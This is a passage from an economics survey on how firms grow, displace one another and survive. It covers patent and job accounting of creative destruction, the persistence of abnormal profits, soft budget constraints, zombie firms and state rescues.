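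The best-fitting simulation also reproduces the crucial statistic poorly. In 2003 to 2013, firms that grew less than threefold created 36% of new jobs in the data but only 21% in the simulation. The simulation also makes established firms too small compared with new ones. No single mix of the three sources fits both facts well, because less creative destruction would narrow the first gap, while more creative destruction by established firms would help correct the second.

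Own improvements may also include changes that few people would call innovation. Ventura (2017), in *Discussion of “How Destructive is Innovation?”*, lists learning by doing, better management and reorganization among the other sources of productivity growth. He also asks why an improvement by a product's owner should not count as creative destruction, since it makes the old version obsolete. The narrower definition, which excludes these improvements, is more useful for studying firms because the owner stays in business. A firm can also improve a product without changing the firm's core features, so a large share of growth from own improvements is compatible with the structural inertia that Hannan and Freeman described.

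### A different answer from patents

Patents give a more direct view of innovation, because each one cites the earlier patents it builds on. Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, studied 23,927 American firms that received at least one patent between 1982 and 1997. They called a patent internal if at least half its citations were to the firm's own earlier patents, and external otherwise. About 21.5% were internal. They then estimated a model in which internal innovations improve a firm's own products and external ones let it take over another firm's products.

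| Share of growth | Job figures, 1983–93 (Garcia-Macia and colleagues) | Patents, 1982–97 (Akcigit and Kerr) |
|---|---|---|
| New firms | 32.5% | 25.7% |
| Established firms taking over others' products | 8.4% | 54.5% |
| Established firms improving their own products | 59.1% | 19.8% |

In both studies, established firms produce between about two-thirds and three-quarters of growth. The findings are almost opposite on whether those firms do this by improving their own products or by taking over other firms' products.

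One reason is that they cover different firms. Akcigit and Kerr deliberately excluded the restaurants, beauty salons and grocery shops that never patent anything, and 14% of their firms had more than 500 employees at some point, compared with about 0.3% in the whole economy. Many ordinary improvements, such as better delivery scheduling, are also never patented.

The citation rule probably exaggerates displacement as well, because where an idea came from is only loosely related to whose sales it will take. If a phone maker improves its own battery by building on a university's patents, the rule counts the new patent as external, even though no other firm has lost a product to the phone maker. The rule would also count a patent as external if 40% of its citations were to the company's own work.

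Garcia-Macia and colleagues assumed that firms improve a product by the same amount, on average, whether they take it over from another firm or already own it. Akcigit and Kerr found that external innovations raised quality by 6.9% on average, compared with 5.1% for internal ones. If that difference held across the economy and the frequency of each kind of innovation stayed the same, creative destruction's share of growth for 1983 to 1993 would rise from 27.5% to about 33%. This would close only a small part of the gap between the studies.

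Akcigit and Kerr also found that larger firms cite their own patents more. They estimate that a firm larger than 90% of innovative firms spends 25% more on a major innovation than the median one does. The largest companies have come to hold more of the economy's assets, so one would expect innovation to shift towards firms improving their own products, as it did in the job figures. Akcigit and Kerr's data end in 1997, too early to test this.

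### How much young firms contribute

Job counts probably overstate how much new firms contribute to growth. In Garcia-Macia and colleagues' estimates based on yearly changes, firms in their first year accounted for 31% of new jobs from 2003 to 2013 but only 9% of productivity growth. Firms more than fifteen years old accounted for 36% of new jobs and 51% of productivity growth. New firms grow largely by taking over other firms' products, which moves many jobs relative to the gain in productivity.

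Adding the firms aged one to five brings young firms' share of growth to 23%. Klenow and Huiyu Li reached a much higher figure in *Innovative Growth Accounting* (2020). They looked at the plants each firm opened and closed, the market shares of those plants, and how fast its surviving plants grew. They estimated that firms up to five years old accounted for almost half of growth between 1982 and 2013, about three times their share of employment.

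Klenow co-wrote both studies, and they use the same census records, so their estimates differ mainly because of how economists infer innovation from data on plants and jobs. If the higher estimate is right, anything that discourages people from founding firms reduces growth considerably, even though most new firms soon close. But neither estimate is much evidence of the value of those closures, because a young firm can contribute by opening a market that nobody served before.

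### Displacement between firms that survive

Creative destruction can be intense even when few firms exit, because a firm with several products can lose some of them and survive. In 2004 the economists Tor Jakob Klette and Samuel Kortum extended Aghion and Howitt's model to such firms. If every product has a 31% chance of being lost to another firm within five years, a firm with one product has a 31% chance of exit. A firm with four products, if it gains none, will lose 1.2 of them on average but has less than a 1% chance of losing all four.

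Firm exit statistics would not record one of the best-known cases of creative destruction this century. Apple was mainly a computer manufacturer when it entered the phone business in 2007. Nokia, then the largest phone maker, lost most of its customers and sold its handset business in 2014, but it still exists as a maker of network equipment.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues' estimates may understate how often this happens. In their simulations, about nine in ten firms have a single product, so a firm that loses a product usually closes. The researchers had no product data for the whole economy, but in manufacturing, where the census records products, firms had almost three times as many products as plants.

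Displacement can also close a workplace without closing the firm that owns it. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues left out establishments that opened or closed, the five-year job destruction rate for 2003 to 2013 fell from 30% to about 10%.

### Better products without better firms

Even if creative destruction accounted for a large share of growth, that would not show that markets select for better firms. In Garcia-Macia and colleagues' model, innovations arrive by chance. A firm with two products is twice as likely to take over a rival's product as a firm with one, but no firm is better at innovating than another of the same size. Products improve steadily because each innovation builds on the last, but the firms that own them don't become more capable, so firm turnover in the model is random drift.

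In *Innovation, Reallocation, and Growth*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues (2018) modeled an economy where firms differ in lasting ways and weak firms employ skilled workers who could do research at stronger ones. They estimated that taxing established firms for continuing to operate could raise welfare by about 1.4%, because the less productive ones would close and release those workers. Subsidizing established firms' research would not have the same benefit, since it would also help weak firms survive and expand.

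Exit could therefore contribute to growth indirectly, by freeing people for better work elsewhere, even though closing inefficient plants added very little in the earlier accounting. But as Garcia-Macia and colleagues point out, this model treats creative destruction as the only source of growth. Closing weak firms would probably help less if many of them were improving their own products.

### What firms do when competition rises

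Dividing growth into sources does not show what would happen if one source disappeared. For example, a firm may improve its product because it fears losing the market, as Schumpeter expected. The resulting growth then counts as coming from the firm's own improvement, even though the threat of being replaced caused it.

Jo and Kim (2026), in *Heterogeneous innovations and growth under imperfect technology spillovers*, examine how such a threat affects different firms. They assume that rivals need time to learn a firm's latest technology, so they often have to build on last year's version. In the table's made-up example, an owner's improvement adds 10% to quality and a rival's adds 15%.

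| | Owner did not improve the product last year | Owner improved the product last year |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's version | 100 | 100 |
| Current version | 100 | 110 |
| Rival's version, built on last year's | 115 | 115 |
| Owner's next version without another improvement | 100 (loses the market) | 110 (loses the market) |
| Owner's next version with another improvement | 110 (loses the market) | 121 (keeps the market) |

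Only an owner that already has a lead can save its market by improving the product again, so these owners work harder on their products when more rivals threaten. Owners without a lead do less, because they will probably lose the market to a successful rival anyway. If rivals could learn the newest version at once, they would reach 126.5 in the second case and win there too, so a lead would offer no protection.

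Jo and Kim tested this with American patent and census data from 1976 to 2016, using self-citations to identify work on a firm's own products. When foreign competition increased after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, firms with a technological lead focused more on improving their own products. A law that made patent applications public sooner had the opposite effect, as the model predicts, because rivals could learn faster. The measure has the same weakness as Akcigit and Kerr's, since we can't tell from a citation whose market an invention will affect.

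When they fitted the model to American manufacturing, more outside competition reduced creative destruction by all domestic firms. It also reduced the growth those firms produced, because a firm that takes over a product improves it more than its owner typically does. The leaders' improvements had made their markets harder to enter, somewhat as Bessen and colleagues found with large firms' in-house software. Fewer leading firms may therefore lose their markets when competition intensifies, and a researcher with only turnover figures could easily conclude that competition had weakened.

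## How long abnormal profits last

Measuring competition by profits avoids some of the problems with counting exits. Under strong competition, firms' profit rates should converge. If a firm earns far more than others, imitators and new entrants should push its profits down to the ordinary level, while investors should move their money out of a firm that earns far less, forcing it to improve or close. Dennis Mueller recalls in *The persistence of profits above the norm*, a chapter of his 1986 book, that in 1963 the economist George Stigler considered this convergence fundamental to judging how competitive an economy is.

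Persistently high profits suggest that rivals cannot copy what a firm does or cannot enter its market, while persistently low profits suggest that weak firms can survive despite competition.

### Slow fading and permanent gaps

Economists usually measure a firm's profit as a share of its assets, then work out how far this is above or below the norm for all companies that year. If $\pi_t$ is the gap in year $t$, the standard model is

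$$\pi_t = a + b\,\pi_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $b$ is the fraction of last year's gap that carries over, $\varepsilon_t$ is this year's luck, and $a$ is a constant that differs between firms. The economist Paul Geroski justified the equation by assuming that profits depend on the threat of entry and that this threat depends on last year's profits.

If luck averages out to zero, the gap settles where $\pi = a + b\pi$. This gives

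$$\text{long-run gap} = \frac{a}{1-b}, \qquad \text{half-life of a shock} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln b}$$

A shock loses half its effect in one year if $b$ is 0.5, and in about three years if $b$ is 0.8.

Suppose the norm is a 5% return on assets, and companies X and Y both earn 10%, or 100% above the norm. X has an $a$ of 0 and a $b$ of 0.8, while Y has an $a$ of 0.25 and a $b$ of 0.5.

| Years later | X's profit above the norm | Y's profit above the norm |
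|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 51% | 56% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% |
| 20 | 1% | 50% |

Y's profits fall faster at first but never return to the norm, and Y goes on earning 7.5% indefinitely. A researcher who looked only at how fast profits fade would wrongly conclude that Y faced stronger competition.

### Fifty years of large American manufacturers

Mueller started this line of research with a 1977 paper. His book, *Profits in the Long Run*, found persistent differences in profits among the 1,000 largest American manufacturers of 1950 and 1972. One chapter, *The persistence of market power*, lists companies whose projected long-run profits were at least 50% above or below the average. The persistent differences came mostly from the permanent part of profits, because the temporary part lost half its value in about a year (the average $b$ was only 0.49).

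Two decades may be too short for competition to eliminate abnormal profits, so Gschwandtner (2004) followed companies from 1950 to 1999 in *Profit Persistence in the “Very” Long Run*. She studied 85 large manufacturers that survived the whole period and 72 that were among the 500 largest in 1950 but later disappeared. The table groups them by their profits in their first three years.

| Starting group | Initial profit, relative to the norm | Projected long-run profit |
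|---|---|---|
| Survivors, highest third | 47% above | 35% above |
| Survivors, middle third | 5% above | 9% above |
| Survivors, lowest third | 30% below | 14% below |
| Exited, highest third | 45% above | 9% above |
| Exited, middle third | 5% below | 19% below |
| Exited, lowest third | 37% below | 41% below |

The most profitable survivors kept about three-quarters of their initial advantage, even though the average $b$ among survivors was 0.34, which implies a half-life of about eight months. Projected profits were significantly above the norm for 22 of the 85 survivors (26%). If no company really differed from the norm, only about two would have appeared significantly above it in a test at the 5% level.

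Another 11 survivors had projected profits significantly below the norm. Half a century of competition had neither eliminated these companies nor raised their profits to the norm. Their survival fits Alchian's criterion of positive profits better than Friedman's of maximum profits, unless they were shrinking relative to better rivals throughout that time.

*Evolution of the largest US corporations 1950-2000* divides similar data into seven samples, including new entrants and companies that disappeared. In every sample, at least 23% of companies had projected profits that did not converge to the norm.

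These shares depend on which companies the researchers could include. Gschwandtner started with 187 survivors and dropped about 40 with extreme figures, which might have been accounting errors. She then dropped companies whose profits showed no clear tendency to return to a stable level, because the long-run gap has no meaning if $b$ is 1. Some companies in this second group may have had the most persistent profits, although the test she used often misses a real tendency to return when the data series is short or noisy.

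### What a sample of survivors leaves out

Most earlier studies covered only surviving companies, which can make profits look more persistent than they are. Suppose 100 companies start out earning 50% above the norm. Half keep the whole advantage, and the other half lose it and go out of business. A researcher who studies only the survivors will find no decline in profits and will miss every case in which competition eliminated high profits, as the theory predicts it should.

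Gschwandtner's figures allow a rough estimate of this bias. Among initially profitable companies, the projected long-run advantage was 35% for those that survived and 9% for those that exited. Her original list had 187 survivors and more than 300 companies that exited. If the companies she could analyse were typical of the rest, the average for the whole group would be about 19%. Studying survivors alone would therefore nearly double the apparent permanent gap, though some gap remains when the companies that exited are included.

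Acquisitions complicate the correction because they also remove some very profitable companies from the sample. Nine of the 72 companies that exited had projected profits significantly above the norm. Leaving such companies out makes high profits look less persistent.

Mergers can also make profit rates converge without competition. Mueller found that they lowered the profit rates of companies that had been earning more than the norm. If a company earning 12% on its assets buys one of equal size earning 6%, the combined company earns 9%, even if neither has lost any customers to a rival.

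### How many long runs luck would produce

Wiggins and Ruefli (2002), in *Sustained competitive advantage*, looked for superior performance among 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years. They found that very few firms achieved it and that it very rarely lasted long. This is compatible with Gschwandtner's result because a lasting advantage need not be large. A company that always earns 6.75% when the norm is 5% has a permanent advantage of 35% without being outstanding.

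Even a long run of outstanding results may be luck, just as a few pairs of coin-tossers in Alchian's example are still playing after a thousand years by chance. In *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (2012), Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed calculated how many such runs to expect by chance among American companies from 1965 to 2008. Raynor and Ahmed explain the method in *Charting superior business performance* (2015), a report for the consultancy Deloitte.

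The researchers first convert each company's yearly profit rate into a percentile rank, adjusted for industry, company size and year. They count how often companies move from each rank to every other rank a year later, then use these frequencies to simulate a series of yearly ranks for every company, keeping its actual starting rank and lifespan. Repeating the simulation many times shows how many long runs at the top to expect.

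The simulated companies tend to keep their ranks from year to year, which makes long runs at the top more likely. In the 2015 report, a company in the top tenth for return on assets had a 52% chance of being there again the next year. The chance of staying put was 64% in the bottom tenth and about 30% in the middle. At those odds, about 36 of 500 companies in the top tenth this year would stay there for five years running, counting this one, compared with practically none if companies drew new ranks at random every year.

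In the simulation, all companies with the same rank have the same prospects, whatever their history. This resembles the standard model with the same $a$ for every company, in which good results fade gradually and no company has a permanent advantage. If real companies have more long runs than simulated ones, at least some of them probably have an advantage that this kind of fading cannot explain.

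Henderson and his co-authors found more sustained high performers than the simulation produced, but they also found that lucky companies were common enough to fool many observers. According to *Lucky or Good?* (2010), a blog post about an earlier version of the research, 45 companies had ranked in the top tenth at least five times, while chance alone would have produced about 37. On those figures, roughly four in five of the apparent high performers could have been lucky. Even the excess of eight is weak evidence, because a count that averages 37 can easily vary by six in either direction.

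The benchmark probably overstates how much luck explains, because its frequencies come from all companies, including any that really are exceptional.

Polson and Scott (2010), in *Good, great, or lucky?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They tested 37,014 listed firms worldwide with at least five years of data. Treating each year as independent evidence, they found 1,076 firms that had very probably outperformed their peers. But good years tend to follow good years, so thirty years of profits contain less information than thirty independent results. If the correlation between one year and the next is 0.5, thirty years contain only about as much information as ten independent results. When they accounted for this correlation, 262 firms remained, or 0.7% of those tested.

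The 0.7% figure is far below Gschwandtner's 26%, partly because Polson and Scott compared each firm with others of similar size, debt, industry, country and market share. This removes much of the profit advantage that comes from a large market share or an industry that is hard to enter, which Gschwandtner's comparison with the economy-wide norm keeps. The figure is therefore closer to the share of firms that do unusually well for their position than to the share with lasting high profits.

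Of the ten firms for which Polson and Scott had the strongest evidence of systematic differences from their peers, four exited because buyers took them over, including the drug maker Wyeth and the tobacco company UST. (Two of the ten seemed to be persistently worse than their peers, so the list is not purely one of winners.)

Raynor and Ahmed describe an anonymous company they call Alpha, which had an almost unbroken run of exceptional profits from 1985 to 2004 before its performance dropped sharply. The standard model gives each company one constant for the whole period, so a twenty-year advantage like Alpha's could look permanent.

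Such cases may help explain why Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2021), in *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability*, reached a very different conclusion from Mueller's. Among companies that survive, they could not reject the hypothesis that all have the same long-run average profitability. In their account, a surviving company's good and bad periods eventually even out. But failing to reject equality does not establish it, because very slow fading is hard to distinguish from a permanent gap. If $b$ is 0.95, more than a third of an initial advantage remains after twenty years.

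Either way, an advantage that takes decades to disappear counts against the view that competition works quickly.

### Whether profits now fade faster

Gschwandtner's average $b$ was 0.34, lower than Mueller's 0.49. She took this as a sign that American competition had strengthened after 1970, when imports increased, but the two samples differ, so the comparison is rough. Baaij, De Jong and Van Dalen (2008) describe mixed results from studies of how persistence has changed over time, including one that found cycles. According to Steve LeCompte's summary of a 1999 paper by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, profitability moved about 40% of the way back to its mean each year in a sample averaging 2,304 firms a year from 1964 to 1995. That corresponds to a $b$ of 0.6 and a half-life of 16 months.

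The gap in profit rates among listed American companies widened between 1980 and 2013. In Raynor and Ahmed's estimates, a company at the 75th percentile earned 8% on its assets in 1980 and one at the 25th percentile earned nothing. By 2013 the figures were 6% and −8%, so the gap had grown from 8 points to 14. This is not what one would expect if competition had been pulling profit rates together more strongly, but it does not prove that the same companies stay ahead. It may also reflect a change in which companies list, since a young firm can now lose money for years while investors wait for it to grow. Displacement of industry leaders has also declined since 2000, which suggests that their positions have become safer, although a leader can keep its rank while its profits shrink.

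Recent theory still predicts convergence. *The invisible hand as an emergent property* (2025) models an economy in which firms move toward goods with higher profit rates until every good earns the same 14% profit rate. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it illustrates how profit rates could converge but is not evidence that they do.

### Why some profits last

Efficiency is the explanation for lasting high profits that is most favourable to markets, since it means that the best firms earn the most. But it only works if rivals fail to catch up. Among makers of gasoline, concrete and other simple goods, leads in efficiency mostly faded within five years, while advantages in demand lasted longer. At least in those trades, loyal customers or a good location would explain decades of high profit better than efficient production.

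Some advantages may last because nobody can identify them. According to Consulting Magazine's *The Three Rules How Exceptional Companies Think* (2013), Raynor and Ahmed identified 344 exceptional companies among more than 25,000, but found no consistent pattern in their behavior in more than five years of research. They later changed their approach and proposed three rules. If a large research team struggled to find what these companies had in common, ordinary competitors would struggle too, and the companies' methods would spread slowly despite being profitable.

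Market power is the main alternative explanation for persistently high profits. Mueller found that companies with such profits had large market shares and sold differentiated products, which customers do not see as interchangeable with competitors' products. But a company could have a large share either because it is better or because competitors cannot enter the market, sometimes because a government helps keep them out.

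The evidence is weak for the simplest version of this explanation, that profits stay high because a few firms dominate an industry. Gort and Singamsetti, in *Concentration and Profit Rates*, found no clear relation between concentration and profits among 507 manufacturers. Gschwandtner found that concentration did not explain survivors' long-run profits, although temporary profits may have faded more slowly in concentrated industries. Crespo-Cuaresma and Gschwandtner found, to their surprise, that profits were less persistent at firms with larger market shares.

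High profits could also be a reward for risk, since investors expect to earn more from ventures that might fail. But among the surviving firms Gschwandtner studied, those with higher long-run profits tended to have steadier profits, which does not fit this explanation well. That relationship was no longer statistically significant once she allowed for differences between industries.

Some lasting abnormal profits may exist only in the accounts. Companies usually treat research, training and advertising as costs of the current year, even when the benefits last longer. Suppose a company has £100 million of factories and £100 million of know-how from past research, and earns £20 million a year after paying for the research needed to keep its know-how up to date. Its accounts show a 20% return because they leave out the know-how, but its real return is 10%. As long as the company keeps up the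 research, its accounts can go on showing 20%, but no rival could earn a real return of 20% by copying it.

Accounting can distort the results in other ways. An old factory that is mostly written off makes a company's assets look small and its return high, which can make high profits seem to last longer. A one-off gain from selling a building raises profit for a single year, so profits seem to fade quickly. Gschwandtner's measure also subtracts interest payments, so a company with a lot of debt looks less profitable than an equally good one without any. She was able to add interest back for 1980 to 1999, and it made no significant difference.

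A company can also earn high profits for decades even though competition erodes the profit on each of its products. Merck, another drug maker among Polson and Scott's ten, sells medicines that patents protect from rivals for a limited time. When a patent expires, cheaper copies take much of the market, and the company needs a new drug to replace the lost income. If it keeps finding new drugs, its profits stay high. Company accounts combine the profits from all these drugs, so economists would need figures for each drug to tell a company that keeps innovating from one that rivals cannot challenge.

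## Bailouts, soft credit and state ownership

Some of the large American manufacturers that survived from 1950 to 1999 earned far less than the norm. A firm with low profits can still pay its own bills, but one that loses money year after year will last only if someone else covers its losses, as governments, banks and parent companies often do.

In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, the Hungarian economist János Kornai (1986) described firms that could spend more than they earned because another institution, typically the state, would cover the difference through subsidies, tax exemptions or cheap credit. He found extreme cases in the socialist economies of Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, and milder ones in mixed economies. Firms with soft budget constraints respond weakly to prices. If the price of steel rises 20% and a ministry pays the extra cost, a factory has little reason to use less steel.

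Kornai (2009), in *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector*, defines a budget's softness as the probability, from 0 to 1, that managers expect to be rescued, so a single rescue does not make a budget soft. Suppose an expansion has an even chance of gaining £30 million or losing £50 million. On average it loses £10 million, so a firm that bears its own losses should refuse it. If the managers think there is a 60% chance that someone else will cover the loss, the firm can expect to gain £5 million. A soft budget can therefore change what firms do even if no rescue happens, and counting bailouts would not measure this effect.

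Kornai illustrates the idea with Hungary's public hospitals. In mid-2002, 42 of the 137 hospitals had large overdue debts to suppliers, and 36 of them received some form of rescue that year. None of the 42 closed or merged until 2007, when five did. A national rescue programme in 2002 covered 30 hospitals, 16 of which had been in a similar programme in 1996. The number of hospitals in trouble fell to 12 by the end of 2003 but climbed to 53 by 2006. Kornai blames overspending by hospitals that counted on another rescue. But the government also limited hospital spending more strictly from 2004, which could have put careful hospitals into debt too.

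### Why rescuers find it hard to refuse

A state may rescue firms out of paternalism or to save jobs. In 1995 the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed that a lender who cares only about profit may also rescue them.

Suppose a lender has put 100 into a project and cannot get any of it back by stopping now. The project needs 50 more and will then return 70. Making the second loan cuts the lender's loss from 100 to 80, so the rescue is worthwhile. But the lender would not have agreed at the start to spend 150 and get back 70.

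The borrower may have known from the start that the project was bad. If managers enjoy a salary and some prestige while the project lasts, they will apply for the first loan because they expect to get the second. A lender that could commit to refusing the second loan would deter such borrowers and avoid the whole loss. But its threat to refuse is not believable, because refusing would cost it 20. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, compare this with other commitment problems, in which someone would gain by making a promise they will later want to break.

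Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to spread credit among many lenders. Suppose the first bank has no money left, so a second bank must provide the 50. The project returns 70 only if the first bank supervises it closely. But the first bank supervises less closely because most of the proceeds will now go to the second, and the return drops to 45. Nobody will lend 50 to get back 45, so the project stops, and borrowers who foresee this never apply. But small lenders may also turn away good projects that are slow to pay, since those need a second loan too.

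### How Japanese banks kept insolvent firms alive

Japan in the 1990s had the conditions for soft credit because many companies relied on one main bank. Share prices fell by about 60% within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992. Many borrowers could no longer repay their loans.

Reserve rules gave the banks another reason to keep lending, according to *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008). A bank usually had to set aside 70% of the value of a loan it classified as "at risk", but at most 15% if it restructured the loan, for example by cutting the interest. The lower requirement applied even if the borrower had no prospect of recovering.

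Caballero and his co-authors call the insolvent borrowers zombies. They identified them by the interest they paid and ignored their profits, because an industry full of firms chosen for low profits would perform badly by definition. For each listed company they calculated the least interest that even an excellent borrower would have to pay:

$$R^* = r_s B_s + r_l B_l + r_b B_b$$

Here $B_s$, $B_l$ and $B_b$ are the company's short-term loans, long-term loans and bonds. The rates are deliberately low. For example, $r_b$ is the lowest rate on any convertible bond issued in the previous five years. Suppose a company owes ¥10 billion in short-term loans, ¥20 billion in long-term loans and ¥10 billion in bonds, and the rates are 2%, 3% and 1%. Its minimum interest bill is ¥0.9 billion. If it pays only ¥0.6 billion, somebody is probably subsidizing it. The test misses companies that took out new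 loans at normal rates to repay old ones.

By this measure, about 30% of the listed companies were zombies in the early 2000s, and they held about 15% of the assets. Both shares had been much lower in the 1980s.

Caballero and colleagues use a model of creative destruction to show how zombies harm other firms. The table scales the model to an industry of 500 firms. The industry replaces half its firms each period, then suffers a lasting fall in profitability.

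| | Before the fall | After it, without subsidies | After it, with banks protecting existing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that exit | 250 | 280 | 250 |
| Firms that enter | 250 | 220 | 210 |
| Firms operating | 500 | 440 | 460 |

When banks prevent the extra exits, the industry stays crowded. The surviving firms hold down prices and keep workers whom others would hire, so fewer new firms can make a profit. To survive, an entrant must be more productive than some existing firms. The exit rate is the same as before the fall, so a researcher who looked only at that rate would see no sign that selection had weakened.

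To test the model, the three economists compared between 1,844 and 2,506 listed companies a year from 1981 to 2002. When the share of an industry's assets held by zombies rose by ten percentage points, healthy firms' annual investment fell by about 2.3% of their capital, and their employment grew about 0.7 percentage points more slowly. If zombies had stayed as rare as before, the typical healthy wholesaler would have made more than three and a half years' worth of additional investment over a decade.

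Those estimates may be too high, because the industries with the most zombies may have had the worst prospects. Caballero and colleagues therefore compared healthy firms with zombies in the same industry and year. The effect on investment remained, and their lower estimate for wholesaling is more than one year's worth of investment. The effect on employment became statistically weak once they allowed for each firm's sales growth. The comparison within industries has its own problem, because healthy firms' investment would also fall relative to zombies' if subsidies simply let zombies invest more.

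Other research on Japan gives more direct evidence about selection. In many industries, the firms that exited were more productive than those that survived. Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that between 1993 and 1999, poorly performing firms often received more bank credit, especially if the bank itself was weak or belonged to the same business group as the borrower.

### Counting zombies in other countries

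Later studies extended the idea to dozens of countries, but with different definitions. In *Corporate zombies*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper, Banerjee and Hofmann (2020) count a company as a zombie if, for two years, its earnings do not cover its interest payments and investors value its assets at less than the median for its industry. The second condition is meant to avoid counting young companies that lose money now but have good prospects.

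*The Rise of the Walking Dead*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Albuquerque and Iyer (2023), also starts with firms whose earnings do not cover their interest. It then requires debt above the industry median and falling inflation-adjusted sales, again for two years. *Global zombie companies*, by Altman, Dai and Wang (2024), identifies zombies by combining interest cover with a model that predicts default.

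The next table applies three of these definitions to made-up companies. The first three pay ordinary rates of interest and have heavy debts.

| Company | Japanese test | BIS test | IMF test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer that cannot cover its interest, with a low share price and falling sales | No | Zombie | Zombie |
| The same retailer, with sales growing slightly | No | Zombie | No |
| Drug developer that cannot cover its interest, with a high share price and falling sales | No | No | Zombie |
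| Profitable builder whose bank has cut its interest below the minimum | Zombie | No | No |

The published shares differ accordingly.

| Study | Companies covered | Share that are zombies |
|---|---|---|
| Caballero and colleagues | Listed, Japan, early 2000s | about 30% |
| Banerjee and Hofmann | Listed, 14 advanced economies, 2017 | 15% |
| Albuquerque and Iyer | Listed, 63 countries, 2021 | over 10% |
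| Albuquerque and Iyer | Private, 43 countries, 2020 | over 5% |
| Altman and colleagues | Listed, 20 largest economies, 2020 | about 7% |

All three international studies find that zombies have become more common. In the BIS figures, their share of listed companies has risen from about 4% in the late 1980s. But most are small, and in 2017 they employed only 5% of listed companies' workers and held 8% of the capital. A later version of *Corporate zombies* estimates that they made up more than 17% of companies in 2020 and held 6% to 7% of assets.

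Many of these companies may have no rescuer. A company that cannot cover its interest can sell property or raise money from shareholders, and Banerjee and Hofmann found that zombies issued more shares than other companies. Shareholders who knowingly fund another year of losses are betting their own money, which is different from a bailout. The evidence on cheap credit conflicts too. Banerjee and Hofmann found that zombies paid about the same interest as healthier companies despite being riskier, while Albuquerque and Iyer found that listed zombies paid more.

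Zombie firms are still subject to selection. About 25% of those that Banerjee and Hofmann identified had left the market by the end of the study, and about 60% had recovered enough to no longer count as zombies. Recovery was often temporary. By 2017, a recovered company had a 17% chance of becoming a zombie again within a year, three times the risk for a company that had never been one.

Low interest rates are one suspected cause of the increase. *The rise of zombie firms*, an earlier BIS study, found that zombies became more common when rates fell, even though low rates make the interest test easier to pass. A firm that earns 4 on debts of 100 fails the test at a rate of 5% but passes at 3%. Major reforms of bankruptcy law reduced the share of zombies by about 1.4 percentage points on average and shortened the time they stayed in the market by 25%, according to *Corporate walking dead*,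 Smith School of Business' summary of the research by Altman and his co-authors.

Healthy firms seem to suffer outside Japan as well. The OECD's *The Walking Dead*, which covers 2003 to 2013, found that the typical healthy firm invested and hired less when zombies held more of its industry's capital. Albuquerque and Iyer found that healthy firms in such industries also exited sooner and fewer new firms entered. If zombies cause those exits, protecting zombies makes selection harsher for other firms.

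Estimates of the damage to whole economies are harder to believe. Banerjee and Hofmann calculate that a one-percentage-point rise in the share of zombie firms lowers annual productivity growth by about 0.1 points in the long run. The rise from 4% to 15% would then have lowered it by about 1.1 points, which is as much as productivity grows each year in many rich countries. Slow growth also turns weak firms into zombies, which probably explains part of the relationship.

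### State-owned firms

A government that owns a firm also rescues it when it is failing. The economist Sergei Guriev argues that officials prefer to keep a failing state firm going and hope it recovers, because selling it would mean recognizing the loss and admitting their failure. This support gives state firms an advantage over private rivals. A firm may therefore even become less productive after the state sells it, which makes privatization unpopular.

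A state can also close its own firms on a large scale, as China did from the late 1990s under a policy known as "grasp the large, let go of the small". The government closed or sold small state firms and merged large ones into industrial groups that it still controlled. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song studied the results in *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small* (2015), using records of individual industrial firms from 1998 to 2007.

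The firms that the state closed were smaller than those it kept or sold, and they produced less per worker and per unit of capital. The remaining state firms caught up with private firms in output per worker but not per unit of capital. Hsieh and Song attribute about 20% of China's productivity growth in those years to changes in the state sector. Officials therefore closed unproductive firms, as a market would have, but a large firm that wasted capital was much more likely to survive than a small one.

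Local governments in China still support favoured companies. In 2020 the city of Hefei led a 7 billion yuan investment in NIO, an electric carmaker that was running out of money. By 2025 carmakers were in a price war severe enough for the central government to campaign against "involution", its word for competition that exhausts everyone involved. The price war is consistent with the Japanese model, in which protected firms push down prices for healthy ones, but also with efficient newcomers cutting their costs. Local support has limits, and Hozon, which made Neta cars and had money from several local governments, entered bankruptcy proceedings in June 2025.

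### The rescues of 2008 and 2020

The strongest argument for rescues is that sound organizations can fail. Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million and holds loans that will be worth £110 million when they fall due, but only £70 million if it must sell them this week. The bank can pay everyone if the depositors wait, but if they all ask for their money now, those at the back of the queue will get nothing, so each has reason to run if the others might. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that a guarantee of deposits can prevent such a run. The guarantor pays nothing if depositors believe the guarantee, because they then have no reason to run.

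In September 2008 the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and a day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. In an essay that the blogger hicksian (2009) quotes at length, Kornai called the expectation of rescue one of the main causes of the financial crisis, and also an effect of it. He thought earlier bailouts had strengthened this expectation, though he offered no measure of what bankers had expected. Even so, he opposed letting every troubled bank and firm collapse, because the damage to others could be catastrophic. He wanted the people responsible to face severe personal consequences, and complained that they often left with large payments and found similar jobs elsewhere.

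The rescue of General Motors came closer to what he wanted. The government put about $80 billion into the car industry and recovered about $70 billion. But GM went through bankruptcy in 2009 and its old shareholders lost everything. Its chief executive resigned at the government's request, and the company dropped Pontiac, Saturn and other brands. GM survived, but on terms that would encourage few managers to take more risks.

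In 2020 the problem was lack of cash. A restaurant that normally makes a profit of £60,000 a year and owes £20,000 a month in rent would be £120,000 in debt after a six-month lockdown, which it could repay in two or three years. But a bank that cannot tell it from a restaurant that was already failing may refuse to lend to either.

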